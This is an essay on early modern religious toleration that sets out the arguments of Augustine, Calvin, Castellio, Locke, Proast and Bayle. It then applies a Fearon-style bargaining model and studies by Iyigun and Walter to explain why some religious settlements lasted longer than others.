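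When the sultan's terms became harsher, Ottoman Christians and Jews could petition, bribe an official, look for a friendlier court or find a consul. These methods helped individuals and sometimes saved a church building, because the government was usually willing to bargain, but they were useless against deportation. Wealth helped a lot, so a merchant in Istanbul had more options than a peasant in the eastern provinces. Calling in a foreign power could win much more, as it did for the Catholics in 1831, but it also made the whole community look disloyal.

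Until 1629 the Huguenots held towns that enabled them to fight, but they lost those towns by fighting. After that they could appeal only to the king's conscience and to judges whom he could remove. Protestants in the Cévennes mountains took up arms again in 1702 and held out for about two years, but won no legal right to worship. Most of those who stayed in France attended Mass when they had to and sometimes risked holding secret services. In 1787 Louis XVI let Protestants marry and register births outside the Catholic Church, but he still did not permit them to worship in public.

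The revocation of the Edict of Nantes in 1685 outraged foreign Protestants, but they had no legal right to intervene because the edict was a domestic French law. Within weeks, Frederick William, the elector of Brandenburg, offered the French refugees land and tax exemptions. But he could not demand their churches back the way his grandson would for the Reformed of Heidelberg in 1719.

The Lutherans of Alsace show how much the legal form mattered. They too lived under Louis XIV, since France had acquired the region from the Empire in stages from 1648. He took Strasbourg's cathedral from them and let Catholics use the choir in many Lutheran village churches. But the Peace of Westphalia covered Alsace, and the other parties to the treaty would have objected if he had broken it openly. Louis did not apply the revocation there, and Lutherans kept holding public services in Strasbourg while soldiers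 were hunting Protestant congregations in the rest of France.

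## What reasons did early modern writers give for tolerating what they condemned?

French churchmen who defended Louis XIV's forced conversions cited Augustine of Hippo, a bishop in Roman North Africa who had died more than twelve centuries earlier. Augustine had supported imperial laws against the Donatists, Christians who had broken with the Catholic Church because they thought cowardly clergy had corrupted it during the pagan persecutions. As a young priest he had wanted to win them back by argument alone, but by 408, when he wrote to the leader of a small Donatist group, he had come to approve of force.

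### If error damns, coercion is mercy

In *Letter 93*, Augustine compared some Donatists to a man delirious with fever who is rushing to destroy himself. Anyone who cared about the man would tie him down, and he would be grateful once he recovered. Other Donatists were lethargic. They admitted that the Catholics were right but would not give up their parents' religion, and Augustine thought a law that cost them money would wake them. He defended fines and exile, but he wanted teaching along with them, because he thought fear alone would be tyranny and teaching alone could seldom break a habit.

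His biblical authority was a parable in Luke's Gospel, in which a householder with empty places at his feast tells a servant to "compel them to come in". He also pointed to Saint Paul, whom Christ had struck blind on the road before he converted. In another letter Augustine asked why God blames shepherds for losing sheep if a bad will should always be left free. His argument can be set out in four steps:

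- People who die outside the true church suffer for ever.
- Penalties joined to teaching bring some of them back.
- Someone who loves another person will hurt him a little to save him from something far worse.
- A Christian ruler who can use such penalties should therefore use them.

Anyone who accepts the first two steps will find it hard to reject the conclusion. A fine is a limited loss and damnation an unlimited one, so even a small chance of saving someone seems worth many fines. Augustine also answered the obvious objections. He granted that some people never respond to penalties, but replied that doctors do not give up medicine because some patients are incurable. Pagan emperors had also coerced Christians, but he thought what mattered was whether a person was being driven towards good or evil. His example was that Pharaoh and Moses both treated the Israelites harshly, Pharaoh because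 he loved power and Moses because he loved them.

His evidence was weaker. He described many former Donatists who now thanked the Catholics for forcing them, but people living under a penal law have good reason to sound grateful.

Later writers extended the argument to killing heretics. Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the thirteenth century, reasoned that if rulers execute men who forge money, they may certainly execute men who corrupt the faith. In October 1553 the Protestant government of Geneva burned Michael Servetus, a Spanish physician who denied the Trinity. Calvin, who had helped bring him to trial, defended the execution in a book the next year. He held that rulers must protect God's honour, and that God had commanded death for anyone who led others into false worship. His ally Theodore Beza supported him, and later called liberty of conscience a devilish doctrine because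 it let everyone go to ruin in his own way.

Augustine justified persecution as a way to help the heretic, so evidence that force never changes minds would have refuted him. It would not have refuted Calvin, who wanted the blasphemy to stop, because an execution stops it whatever the heretic believes. People who condemn a practice often have Calvin's kind of reason, since they want the practice to end and may care little about converting those who practise it.

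### Castellio on doubt and killing

Sebastian Castellio, a scholar at Basel who had once worked with Calvin, answered him in 1554 with *Concerning Heretics*, published under a false name. He wrote that after long investigation he could find only one meaning for "heretic", a person with whom we disagree. He added that a man who was orthodox in one city was a heretic in the next, so a traveller would have to change his faith as often as he changed his money.

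Castellio argued that a judge must be very sure before he orders an execution, because nobody can undo it. Judges can be sure about murderers, since Jews, Turks and Christians all agree that murder is wrong. But learned and sincere Christians who read the same Bible still disagree about the Trinity, baptism and predestination, so Castellio concluded that no court can be sure enough about such doctrines to kill for them.

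Beza thought this would dissolve Christianity, because if the Trinity was too doubtful to enforce, it might be too doubtful to preach. Smith (2004), in *Toleration and Liberal Commitments*, objects instead that doubt by itself gives a person no reason to tolerate anything. People reject for themselves ideas they think are probably false and harmful, despite some risk of being wrong, and the risk is no greater when they reject those ideas on behalf of others.

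Besides appealing to doubt, Castellio argued that a person who mistakenly rejects a doctrine can change his mind later, but a court that mistakenly burns Servetus cannot bring him back. This is a good reason to require more certainty before killing someone than before believing a doctrine, but a much weaker reason to oppose fines. It also would not have persuaded Beza, who thought that a heretic left at liberty would cause other people to lose their souls, which is also irreversible.

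In a later reply to Calvin, Castellio wrote that to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine but to kill a man. Servetus had fought with arguments and books, and Castellio thought Calvin should have answered him the same way. Castellio is surely right that killing a man doesn't defend a doctrine, if defending it means showing that it is true. But killing Servetus did stop him from spreading his own doctrine, which Calvin also wanted.

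### The politiques on civil peace

In France the case for toleration came mostly from Catholic lawyers and officials. Their opponents called them *politiques*, an insult suggesting that they cared more about the state than about God. Michel de l'Hôpital, the chancellor, told an assembly of the French estates in 1560 that it was folly to expect peace between people of different religions. By January 1562 he had changed his mind. He said the king's advisers had to consider how people could live together, whichever religion was true, and that even an excommunicated man was still a citizen.

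His argument did not rely on any doctrine that a strict Catholic would reject. He argued that a king's first duty is to preserve his kingdom, that the Huguenots were too numerous to suppress without civil war, and that such a war would ruin the kingdom and probably the church with it. The king should therefore let them worship. A royal edict that month allowed them to worship outside the towns.

War broke out within weeks anyway, because enough people on both sides preferred to fight. The argument also depended on the size of the Huguenot population, as the lawyer Jean Bodin accepted in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576). He argued that a ruler should not use force against a sect he could crush only by wrecking the state, but should forbid public dispute about religion where everybody still agreed about it. By this reasoning, Louis XIV's main mistake in revoking the Edict of Nantes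 in 1685 was to underestimate the harm to France.

Smith observes that nobody much admires a ruler who would crush his subjects if he could afford to. But he thinks practical reasons did much to make states that had fought over the true religion accept coexistence. A ruler could accept such reasons as soon as he ran out of money, without changing any of his beliefs.

### Williams on forced worship

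The Massachusetts authorities banished Roger Williams, a Puritan minister, in 1635, and he went on to found Providence, the first settlement in Rhode Island. He held firm religious convictions, thought nearly every church of his day corrupt, and refused to take communion with most other Christians. But in *The Bloudy Tenent of Persecution* (1644) he demanded freedom of worship for Protestants, Catholics, Jews, Muslims and pagans.

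Roger Williams's main argument was that God accepts only willing worship. A law that makes unbelievers attend church therefore adds hypocrisy to their other sins and fills the church with people who do not belong there. He compared forcing a conscience to rape. He also thought rulers were unreliable guides in religion. England had changed its official religion four times between 1534 and 1559 as one monarch succeeded another, and most people had conformed each time.

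John Cotton, a leading minister in Boston, defended the Massachusetts policy by arguing that a heretic whom the church had corrected once or twice must by then see the truth. If the heretic persisted, Cotton reasoned, he was sinning against his own conscience, so a magistrate who punished him was not persecuting him for conscience. Williams replied that this made the persecutor the judge of what his victim secretly believed. Any persecutor could use Cotton's argument to claim that he was only punishing bad faith.

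John Locke later gave an example of the corruption Williams feared. English law required people to take communion in the Church of England before they could hold public office, and the authorities had threatened to revoke the licences of ale-sellers who did not receive it. In the *Third Letter* excerpts in *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), Locke asks what could profane the sacrament more than this. Even a devout Anglican who cared nothing for dissenters had reason to be troubled by it.

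The argument works only for people who value sincere worship. A persecutor who just wants to stop the Mass will not mind if former Catholics are insincere Protestants. For people who do value sincerity, it is a good argument, and an entirely religious one. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Religious Origins of Religious Tolerance*, the historian Eric Nelson argues that writers first defended toleration on religious grounds, as Williams certainly did, and rejects the familiar story that Europeans became tolerant by turning away from religion.

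### Locke on what rulers may do

Locke at first opposed toleration. In essays of 1660 to 1662 he argued that most details of worship were "indifferent", meaning that God had neither commanded nor forbidden them, so a ruler could dictate them for the sake of order. Others used the same idea to defend toleration, but it did little to help people who condemned each other's worship. A Puritan might agree that the law should leave indifferent things free and still insist that a priest's white surplice was popish and intolerable.

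By 1667 Locke had changed his mind. In his introduction to the 2010 edition of Locke, Mark Goldie is not sure why, but he mentions Locke's 1666 visit to the German town of Cleves, where he was astonished to see Lutherans, Calvinists and Catholics worshipping openly and living in peace. Locke wrote his most famous defence of toleration, *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, in Holland in 1685, just after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes.

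Locke answered Augustine's claim that persecution could be merciful by questioning the persecutors' motives. He wrote that he would believe they acted out of love when he saw them use fire and sword on their own friends for breaking the Gospel's commands. This was a fair criticism of Louis XIV's court, but it does not refute Augustine's argument, because a persecutor could be consistent. Calvin's Geneva, for example, punished its own church members for adultery and drunkenness.

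Locke's better arguments begin with the source of a ruler's authority. A ruler has only the powers that God or the people gave him. On Locke's reading of the evidence, God has given nobody authority to force another person's religion. The people cannot have given it either, because nobody can hand over the care of his own salvation and agree to believe whatever someone else chooses. So rulers have no such authority, and their business is to protect life, liberty and property.

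An Augustinian would reject the claim about God, since Saint Paul calls the ruler God's minister who punishes evildoers. Locke's reply addresses both Augustine's kind of reason and Calvin's. Idolatry may be a sin, he says, but so are greed, idleness and lack of charity, and no one thinks the magistrate should punish those. The law of Moses ordered death for idolaters, but it applied to ancient Israel, where God was the lawgiver, and even there foreigners did not have to adopt the Jewish religion.

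Nearly everyone who condemns a practice leaves some other evils unpunished, so it is fair to ask why this one should be punished. Locke's test was whether the practice injured anyone else, so he would let a congregation sacrifice a calf but not an infant. His claim that one person's damnation does not harm his neighbours was more controversial than it sounds now, because many people still feared that God punished whole towns for heresy.

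### Can force change a mind?

Locke's best-known argument is that persecution cannot save souls. True religion consists of inward belief, and people cannot change what they believe just because someone threatens them. Prison and torture can make people attend church or sign a creed, but they can't make anyone believe it.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, saw the gap in this argument. In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), he conceded that force could not produce belief directly. But he argued that most people inherit their religion and never think about it, and that moderate penalties might make them stop and listen to arguments. Force could help "indirectly and at a distance", a phrase he defended again in 1691. His argument was close to what Augustine had said about lethargic Donatists, and it does not require anyone to believe on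 command.

Locke wrote two long replies and left another unfinished. In his *Third Letter* (1692) he pointed out that English law fined dissenters who had studied religion for years, but not conformists who had never thought about it. He had asked people of all ranks about the penal laws, and none had ever imagined that the laws were meant to make them study religion.

He also argued that force cannot help people tell prejudice from truth. A Muslim takes it for granted that the Quran comes from God, and many Christians do the same with the Bible. Penalties may shake either belief, but they don't help either believer find out whether his own is mistaken.

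On moderation, Locke reviewed the laws of Elizabeth I. In 1559 anyone who stayed away from church was fined a shilling for each Sunday or holiday. That did not produce enough conformity, so in 1581 Parliament raised the fine to £20 a month. From 1587 offenders who fell behind on the payments could lose all their goods and two-thirds of their land. Under an act of 1593 those who still refused to conform were imprisoned, then exiled, and faced death if they refused to leave or returned. Locke asked where, on Proast's principles, the penalties should have stopped. If their purpose is to make people reconsider, the most stubborn will always seem to need harsher ones.

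These are good arguments against the laws England had, but Proast could have asked for better laws. A government could fine people for failing to read a set book and stop once they had read it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes this argument in *Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988). People may not be able to choose their beliefs, but what they believe depends on what they read, hear and pay attention to, and a government can control much of that. It can ban one set of books, require another and choose the schoolteachers. Waldron concludes that Locke has not shown persecution to be irrational.

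The historical record supports Waldron over the long run. The Habsburgs suppressed Protestant worship in Bohemia in the 1620s, and a century later the country was overwhelmingly Catholic. Many of the first converts were surely pretending, but their grandchildren grew up with Catholic priests and schools. Louis XIV counted on the same process with Huguenot children.

Waldron's second complaint applies even if Locke was right about the facts. By arguing that persecution is irrational, Locke criticises the persecutor for wasting his effort and says little about the wrong he does to his victims. Locke's account of rights and the limits of government does address that wrong, but a persecutor who accepted only the inefficacy argument could respond by looking for a more effective method.

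### Every prince is orthodox to himself

Locke also argued that rulers should not enforce religion even if force could change minds. He held that there is only one true religion, and that princes disagree about religion as much as they do about everything else. If rulers may enforce the truth, each will enforce what he takes to be the truth, and the king of Denmark will have as much right to punish dissenters in Copenhagen as the king of England has in London. Only one country would be right, and everywhere else the law would drive people towards damnation.

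Locke's argument depends on free inquiry working fairly well, as some invented figures show. Suppose there are ten countries of equal size, and 15 percent of people in each would find the true religion if left alone. If every ruler enforces his own religion, 90 percent find the truth in the one country whose ruler is right, and 5 percent in each of the other nine. The average is 13.5 percent, slightly lower than without enforcement. But if only 10 percent would find the truth when left alone, enforcement does better. Locke was confident that truth "would do well enough" if governments left it alone.

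A ruler who is sure that his religion is true can also reply to Locke that he governs only one country. If he enforces his religion, the share of believers at home rises from 15 to 90 percent. If he refrains, the emperor in Vienna will still persecute Protestants. Locke has shown that it would be bad to give all rulers this power, but not that any particular ruler would do harm by using it.

Even a ruler who is certain of his religion has to consider what his co-religionists abroad will suffer if other rulers retaliate, as Protestant princes did against the Elector Palatine in 1719.

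Locke also noticed that people's principles changed with their power. In his story, a few destitute Christians arrive in a pagan country and receive food and homes. While they are weak, they keep every agreement. Then the ruler becomes a Christian, and they demand that the pagans convert or lose their land and perhaps their lives. The pagans' mistake was to rely on promises from people who believed idolatry must be rooted out as soon as anyone could.

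### Bayle and the sincere persecutor

Pierre Bayle was a Huguenot in exile at Rotterdam whose brother, a Calvinist minister, had died in a French prison in 1685. The next year he published a book-length answer to Augustine's use of the parable, the *Philosophical Commentary on the Words of the Gospel*. Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle's Theory of Toleration*, reconstructs its main argument as a reduction to absurdity:

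- Suppose God really did order the true church to convert people by force.
- Every church believes that it is the true one, so every church will think the order is meant for it.
- Each will then persecute the others, including whichever one really is true.
- God would have foreseen this, and it would defeat the purpose of the order, so he cannot have given it.

A believer can accept this without doubting his own religion or thinking that force never works. He only has to admit that others are as convinced as he is, which is obvious from their behaviour.

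Defenders of persecution argued that God gave the right to use force only to the true church, so heretics who claimed it were usurpers. Bayle replied that conscience binds people even when it is mistaken, because a man who believes God has commanded something but refuses to do it shows contempt for God, whether or not God really commanded it.

His example is a man who meets a beggar and wrongly takes him for a crook. The man does wrong if he drives the beggar away, but he would do worse to give him money while believing he shouldn't. So if God had ordered persecution, sincere heretics would be obliged to persecute the true church. They might not even be to blame for their heresy, because human reason cannot settle questions such as the Trinity, and a careful person can honestly get them wrong.

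This reply seems to give the persecutor a defence. If everyone must follow his conscience, a fanatic who sincerely believes he should burn heretics must burn them, and Bayle apparently cannot object. Many scholars regard this as a fatal flaw. Pierre Jurieu, a Huguenot theologian and fellow refugee, accused Bayle of holding that any crime becomes good once a person has persuaded himself that it is.

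Solère thinks the critics confused two stages of the argument. When Bayle says that heretics would do right to persecute, he is supposing, for the sake of argument, that God ordered persecution. Once he drops that supposition, persecution is wrong in itself, because it makes people act against their own consciences. For Bayle, an action is good only if it is right in itself and the person believes it to be right. The sincere fanatic meets only the second condition. He would sin more by ignoring his conscience, but he still commits a crime by following it. He is to blame for having such a conscience, because reason can show anyone that persecution is wrong, even though it cannot settle disputes about the Trinity.

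This makes Bayle consistent, and it allows other people to stop the fanatic. Bayle said plainly that a magistrate may punish a man who kills for conscience's sake. But the argument gives the fanatic himself no reason to stop until he accepts that persecution is wrong. Augustine concluded, after years of thought, that persecution could be an act of love. Bayle has to say that Augustine could have known better, which is what Augustine would have said about him.

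### Whom they would not tolerate

All these writers limited toleration, and most excluded people they thought could not be trusted to keep the peace. Castellio would let magistrates punish people who denied God or openly blasphemed, because he held that this punished them for having no religion rather than for having the wrong one. L'Hôpital saw toleration of the Huguenots as an unhappy necessity, and Bodin wanted judges to hunt down witches.

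Roger Williams went furthest. In a letter of 1655, he compared a state to a ship that carries Protestants, Catholics, Jews and Muslims. He argued that the captain should not force anyone to attend the ship's prayers or give up their own, but may punish anyone who refuses to pay their fare, help with the common defence or obey orders. Williams detested Quaker teaching and wrote a long book against it, but Rhode Island let Quakers settle.

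Locke completely excluded atheists from toleration, because he thought that people who did not fear God had no reason to keep promises. He also excluded churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign ruler. Allison (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Toleration*, points out that Locke's example was a Muslim bound to obey the mufti in Constantinople, though most readers would have thought of Catholics and the pope. Goldie emphasises that Locke's objection to Catholics was political. They were said to believe that the pope could depose heretical princes and that nobody had to keep promises made to heretics. Catholics who gave up these beliefs could have been tolerated on Locke's principles, even though he found the Mass absurd.

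Unlike Locke, Bayle thought atheists could live decently in society, but he still allowed the state to punish those who spread atheism, because they could not claim to be obeying God. He also wanted to keep Catholics out of power wherever they would use it to persecute, while protecting their persons, their property and their private worship.

Excluding people who intend to persecute is reasonable, since a settlement can't survive if one party plans to destroy it. But it gives rulers an easy excuse for intolerance. Louis XIV's ministers could say that Huguenots had once rebelled from their fortified towns, just as English Protestants could say that Catholics took orders from Rome.

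### Which arguments work on someone who is certain?

Arguments about the nature of belief will persuade someone who is certain that a practice is evil, and has some power to suppress it, only if he wants to change people's minds. Locke's argument that force is ineffective needs the premise that force cannot produce belief, even indirectly, which Proast and Waldron give good reasons to doubt. Williams needs only the weaker claim that force produces many hypocrites, which is plainly true. But neither argument would have given Calvin a reason to let Servetus publish, because Calvin's aim was to silence him.

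Castellio's case against executing heretics depends on doubt, which a person who is certain of his doctrine does not have. Such a person might still agree that people in general are often wrong when they feel certain, and so accept a rule against irreversible penalties. Bayle asks less of the believer, who can remain sure of his own doctrine if he admits that careful people may honestly reject it. That is a reason not to hate them, but it does not show that he should tolerate them. Kilcullen and Kukathas remark in *Bayle & Religious Conflict* that many people find it natural to block dangerous ideas even if they don't believe that God has commanded it.

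The politiques' argument that war does too much harm works on anyone who has something to lose, whatever he believes. The argument from reciprocity does too, if the other side can retaliate. A Catholic prince who is certain that Lutheran worship offends God may still allow it if Lutheran princes would otherwise close Catholic churches, because he is certain that closing them would offend God too. Without such a threat, reciprocity is only an appeal to fairness, and the prince can answer, as Augustine did, that the two cases are different because he is right.

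Locke's argument about the magistrate's commission doesn't depend on doubt or fear. A person can be certain that a practice is evil and still conclude that he has no authority to stop it, as he presumably does with his neighbour's greed. This makes it the best of these arguments for someone who is both certain and strong, though it will fail if he believes that God has put him in charge of other people's souls. Louis XIV believed something close to that, and by 1685 nobody in France was able to punish him for acting on it.

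## Why did some settlements last longer than others?

The Edict of Nantes lasted 87 years. Germany went 63 years without a general war after the Peace of Augsburg, and the religious terms of Westphalia stayed in force until the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806. The parties to all three settlements condemned each other at the time and long afterwards, so something other than mutual approval kept the peace. Understanding how condemnation affects a bargain helps explain what did.

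### A bargain between sides that condemn each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both sides lose men and money by doing so. Both would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division the war ended with. In his example, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

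Because war harms both sides, there is a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's result assumes that each side has some true chance of winning, that neither likes gambling, and that they can divide the thing in dispute as finely as they want.

In Fearon's model, neither player cares what the other does with the money. The following extension is not in his article. Suppose A and B divide a territory of size 1, and each values its own share at 1 per unit and the other's share at −c per unit. If c is 0, neither side condemns the other. If c is 1, a Catholic prince thinks a Lutheran village is as bad as a Catholic village is good. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole territory, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by k.

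If A gets a share s, peace is worth s − c(1 − s) to A, and war is worth p − c(1 − p) − k. A prefers peace when

s − c(1 − s) > p − c(1 − p) − k,

which simplifies to s > p − k/(1 + c). The same steps for B give s < p + k/(1 + c). Both sides therefore prefer a split to war whenever A's share is within k/(1 + c) of A's chance of winning. With even odds and a cost of 0.2, the range looks like this:

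| How much each side condemns the other (c) | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The top row is Fearon's $100 example. The range narrows in the lower rows because a village that passes from B to A now benefits A twice, as a gain for its own religion and as a loss for the one it condemns. The prize grows while the cost of fighting stays the same. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the sides could win, so in his terms condemnation lowers the cost of war.

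In this model, some deal always exists as long as war does some damage and c is finite, so people who detest each other's religion can still gain by dividing the land. But the deal is more fragile when c is high. Suppose the two sides agree on equal halves when their odds of winning a war are even. A will prefer fighting to keeping the old border once its chance of winning passes 0.70 if c is 0, but 0.55 if c is 3. A single inheritance or a new ally could raise A's chance past 0.55.

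Condemnation also makes overconfidence more dangerous. Fearon points out that if both sides are too confident of winning, there may be no split that both will accept. With c at 0, they can still strike a deal when each believes it has a 70 percent chance of victory, but with c at 3, no deal is possible if each puts its chances above 55 percent. People who expected God to help them in battle probably overrated their chances more often than most.

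If only A condemns the other side, with c at 3 for A and 0 for B, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.70. A can hold out for more than if it were indifferent, so a negotiator gains by exaggerating his horror. Ferdinand may well have been sincere when he told the Lutherans at Augsburg that he had a conscience too, but it was also a good bargaining move.

### When the model breaks down

As c grows, the range shrinks towards the single point where A's share equals its chance of winning. If A thinks B's practice is infinitely bad, this calculation can't rank A's options, because any split that leaves B something is infinitely bad for A, and so is any war that A might lose. A might then choose whatever has the best chance of ending the practice. A split has no chance of doing that, so A would fight however much harm the war would do. Konrad Braun, the jurist who said at Augsburg that Catholics must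 never guarantee heretics their freedom, reasoned more or less like this.

The model also assumes that harm grows with territory. If the harm instead comes from the practice existing anywhere at all, an equal split is better than war only when each side counts that harm as less than 0.4 (again with even odds and a loss of 0.2 from fighting), so even moderate condemnation is enough to rule it out.

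Other assumptions in the model make war look more attractive than it was. One is that the winner ends the practice he condemns. Charles V won at Mühlberg in 1547 and still couldn't get most Protestants to obey his Interim. If much of the heresy would survive a victory, fighting is worth less and the range of possible deals widens.

Some things also seem impossible to divide, such as a bishop's office. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war, because the parties can usually pay each other, link the quarrel to another one, take turns or draw lots. He remarks that doubtless nobody thought of letting two rival candidates for the Spanish throne alternate. The negotiators of 1648 arranged something similar at Osnabrück, where Catholic bishops were to take turns with Protestant princes. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that the sides can bargain even over something indivisible. They could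 draw lots with the same odds as a war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting, though it would be hard to get the loser to accept the result.

Fearon calls this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a certain deal to war, but they can't make it because at least one of them will later have a reason to break it. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are especially likely to cause commitment problems.

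Suppose the sides are evenly matched today, but B expects A's chance of winning to rise to 0.6 soon and expects A to then demand 60 percent of the territory. Ignoring what happens in the meantime, if c is 0, fighting now is worth 0.3 to B and waiting is worth 0.4, so B waits. If c is 3, fighting now is worth −1.2 and waiting is worth −1.4, so B attacks now. A could promise not to ask for more, but B has no reason to believe it. In general, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than k/(1 + c), which is half the width of the range of deals.

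The Cologne War of 1583 fits this pattern. The archbishop's conversion threatened to give Protestants a majority of the electors, and Catholics fought instead of waiting to see how that majority would behave.

### A handful of cases

The three Christian settlements and the Ottoman arrangements are only four cases, and there are more than four plausible reasons why some lasted longer than others, so almost any theory can fit them.

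The well-known settlements are also a biased sample, because people mostly remember the ones that lasted or collapsed spectacularly. France had a series of religious peaces before the Edict of Nantes, and the one signed at Longjumeau in March 1568 lasted about six months. If we counted all of these, we would conclude that sixteenth-century religious peaces usually failed quickly.

The cases are not independent either, since the negotiators of the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 had studied what went wrong after the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. How long a settlement lasted also depends on what counts as its end. Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685, but he had been closing Huguenot churches for more than twenty years by then.

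Social scientists have looked for larger samples, either by counting wars in early modern Europe or by studying modern civil wars. These studies also have flaws, but researchers can use them to test a theory against cases that did not inspire it.

### Exhaustion and the balance of power

Exhaustion, the most familiar explanation, helps to explain why people sign a peace but is a poor explanation of why they keep it. In the model, exhaustion raises k, the cost of another war, which widens the range of deals. But armies recover. The French wars of religion stopped and restarted for 36 years, as one truce after another gave both sides time to raise money and troops.

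Not everyone was exhausted in 1648, either. France kept fighting Spain for another eleven years. By the time of the Heidelberg crisis in 1719, nobody of fighting age could remember the Thirty Years' War, yet the princes still did not go to war. Perhaps stories of the war kept people afraid of another one, but that is not the same as being exhausted by it.

A balance of power better explains why some settlements lasted, at least in Germany. Catholic and Protestant princes both kept their armies after the settlements of 1555 and 1648, so a prince who broke the peace could expect armed resistance. In France, the Huguenots lost their fortified towns in 1629, and Louis XIV later destroyed their churches at little risk to himself.

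But about thirty years passed between the loss of the towns and the first serious pressure, and Ottoman Christians and Jews lived for centuries under rulers they could never have defeated. In both cases the ruler benefited from the people he tolerated, as the sultan did from the poll tax. In the model, this benefit reduces c because it offsets part of the ruler's dislike. Toleration lasted only while he thought the minority was more useful than dangerous.

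### A common enemy

The Ottoman Empire was the main outside threat to the Habsburgs while the Reformation spread through Germany. Charles V and Ferdinand needed soldiers and taxes from Lutheran estates to defend Hungary and Austria, and the Lutherans asked for religious concessions in return. The economist Murat Iyigun tested whether this was part of a wider pattern.

*Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism* (Iyigun 2006) compares the number of violent conflicts among Europeans with the number of Ottoman military engagements in Europe for each year from 1450 to 1600, using a catalogue of conflicts that each killed at least 32 people. It controls for population, a trend over time and the previous year's conflicts. Each additional Ottoman engagement was associated with about 0.5 fewer conflicts among Europeans, roughly a third of the yearly average of 1.43. Europeans fought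 each other more when the Ottomans were busy with revolts at home or wars elsewhere, though this result was less consistent.

The sultans may have timed their attacks according to what the Europeans were doing, which could distort Iyigun's estimate. He replies that an invader would prefer to attack while his enemies are fighting each other. That would make Ottoman attacks coincide with wars among Europeans, so the true calming effect might be larger than he estimates. His reply is reasonable, but other parts of the evidence are weaker. When he grouped the data into five-year periods from 1400 to 1750, Ottoman campaigns in Europe no longer had a statistically significant effect. He also counted each conflict once, whether it killed forty people or many thousands.

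Iyigun's results for wars between Protestants and Catholics matter most here, and they are mixed. Ottoman campaigns in Europe made such wars less likely, as he expected. But Ottoman distractions elsewhere also seemed to make them less likely, although his theory predicts the opposite. The test also began in 1450, 67 years before there were any Protestants. *Luther and Suleyman* (Iyigun 2008), the published version of the study, looks at wars between the two camps from the 1520s to the 1650s and again finds fewer of them when the Ottomans were active in Europe. Its estimates for Europe as a whole are more modest, with Ottoman conquests around 1500 reducing the number of new conflicts among Europeans by roughly 25 percent.

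The bargaining inside Germany is more persuasive evidence than the regressions. In 1526 the Diet at Speyer would not discuss help for Hungary until it had dealt with the religious question, and Ferdinand gave way because he could not risk sending the estates home. Three years later, with an Ottoman army outside Vienna, Protestants joined the defence without setting conditions. Iyigun, following the historian Stephen Fischer-Galati, says they never again helped against the Ottomans without first getting something in return.

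A review of Iyigun's later book, *War, Peace, and Prosperity in the Name of God*, on the economic history site EH.net adds that rulers had crushed earlier heresies, but this time they had already committed the resources they needed to fighting the Ottomans.

A common enemy can therefore help to explain why Charles and Ferdinand accepted Lutheranism at all. It may also partly explain why the Diet broke up without a resolution in 1608, two years after the emperor made peace with the sultan, though there were plenty of other reasons for that failure. But the Peace of Westphalia still held after 1699, when the Habsburgs had driven the Ottomans out of most of Hungary and the threat was much smaller.

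An outside enemy helps a settlement last only if it threatens both groups. Such a threat pushed German Catholics and Lutherans together. But war with Iran led the Ottoman government to treat the Kizilbash as traitors, and war with Russia later led it to treat the Armenians the same way, which made both minorities much less safe.

### Someone to enforce the terms

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter asked why civil wars so rarely end in negotiated peace. She found that the two sides often agree on the issues and then go back to fighting because they can't trust each other to carry out the terms. Two countries that make peace both keep their armies, but enemies in a civil war have to disband theirs and join a single state, and whoever disarms first may not survive a betrayal.

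Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel forces in Rhodesia, said in 1977 that he would rather let the white leader Ian Smith hold every seat in parliament, with the rebels controlling the army, than win a majority while Smith kept the soldiers. The Huguenots who held on to their garrisons seem to have reasoned similarly.

Walter studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. An outside power guaranteed the safety of the parties in six of them, and all six ended in a successful settlement. Only two of the other 35 did, in Colombia and Yemen. Neither war had organised partisan armies that could launch a surprise attack, so the parties did not face a dangerous period of disarmament. Guarantees predicted settlement better than the other explanations she tested, including the cost of the war, military stalemate, how easily the sides could divide the country, and whether they differed in ethnicity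 or religion. Her later book, *Committing to Peace*, covers the wars up to 1992 and reaches much the same conclusion.

Comparing six out of six with two out of 35 overstates the effect of guarantees, because most of the 35 wars never reached formal talks. Among all 17 wars that reached talks, the comparison is six out of six with a guarantee against two out of 11 without one. That difference is still large, but the sample is very small.

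Walter counted large foreign armies as guarantees if they brought peace, so the outcome partly determined how she classified the cause. Outside powers may also offer guarantees mainly where they expect peace to hold. Some of the settlements she counted as successes did not last. Civil war returned to Sudan in 1983, eleven years after the settlement there. She also counted a successful settlement in Lebanon in 1976, but historians usually date that country's civil war from 1975 to 1990.

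Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* raises a more general difficulty. If mistrust makes peace impossible, long wars should end with one side's defeat, but many end in negotiated settlements.

Walter's theory still explains the difference between Germany and France well. German princes stayed armed, so their settlements resembled peace between countries, and the Peace of Augsburg lasted for decades without an outside guarantor. The Huguenots were more like rebels in a civil war. They gave up their towns to a king who still had an army, and no foreign power had promised to protect them.

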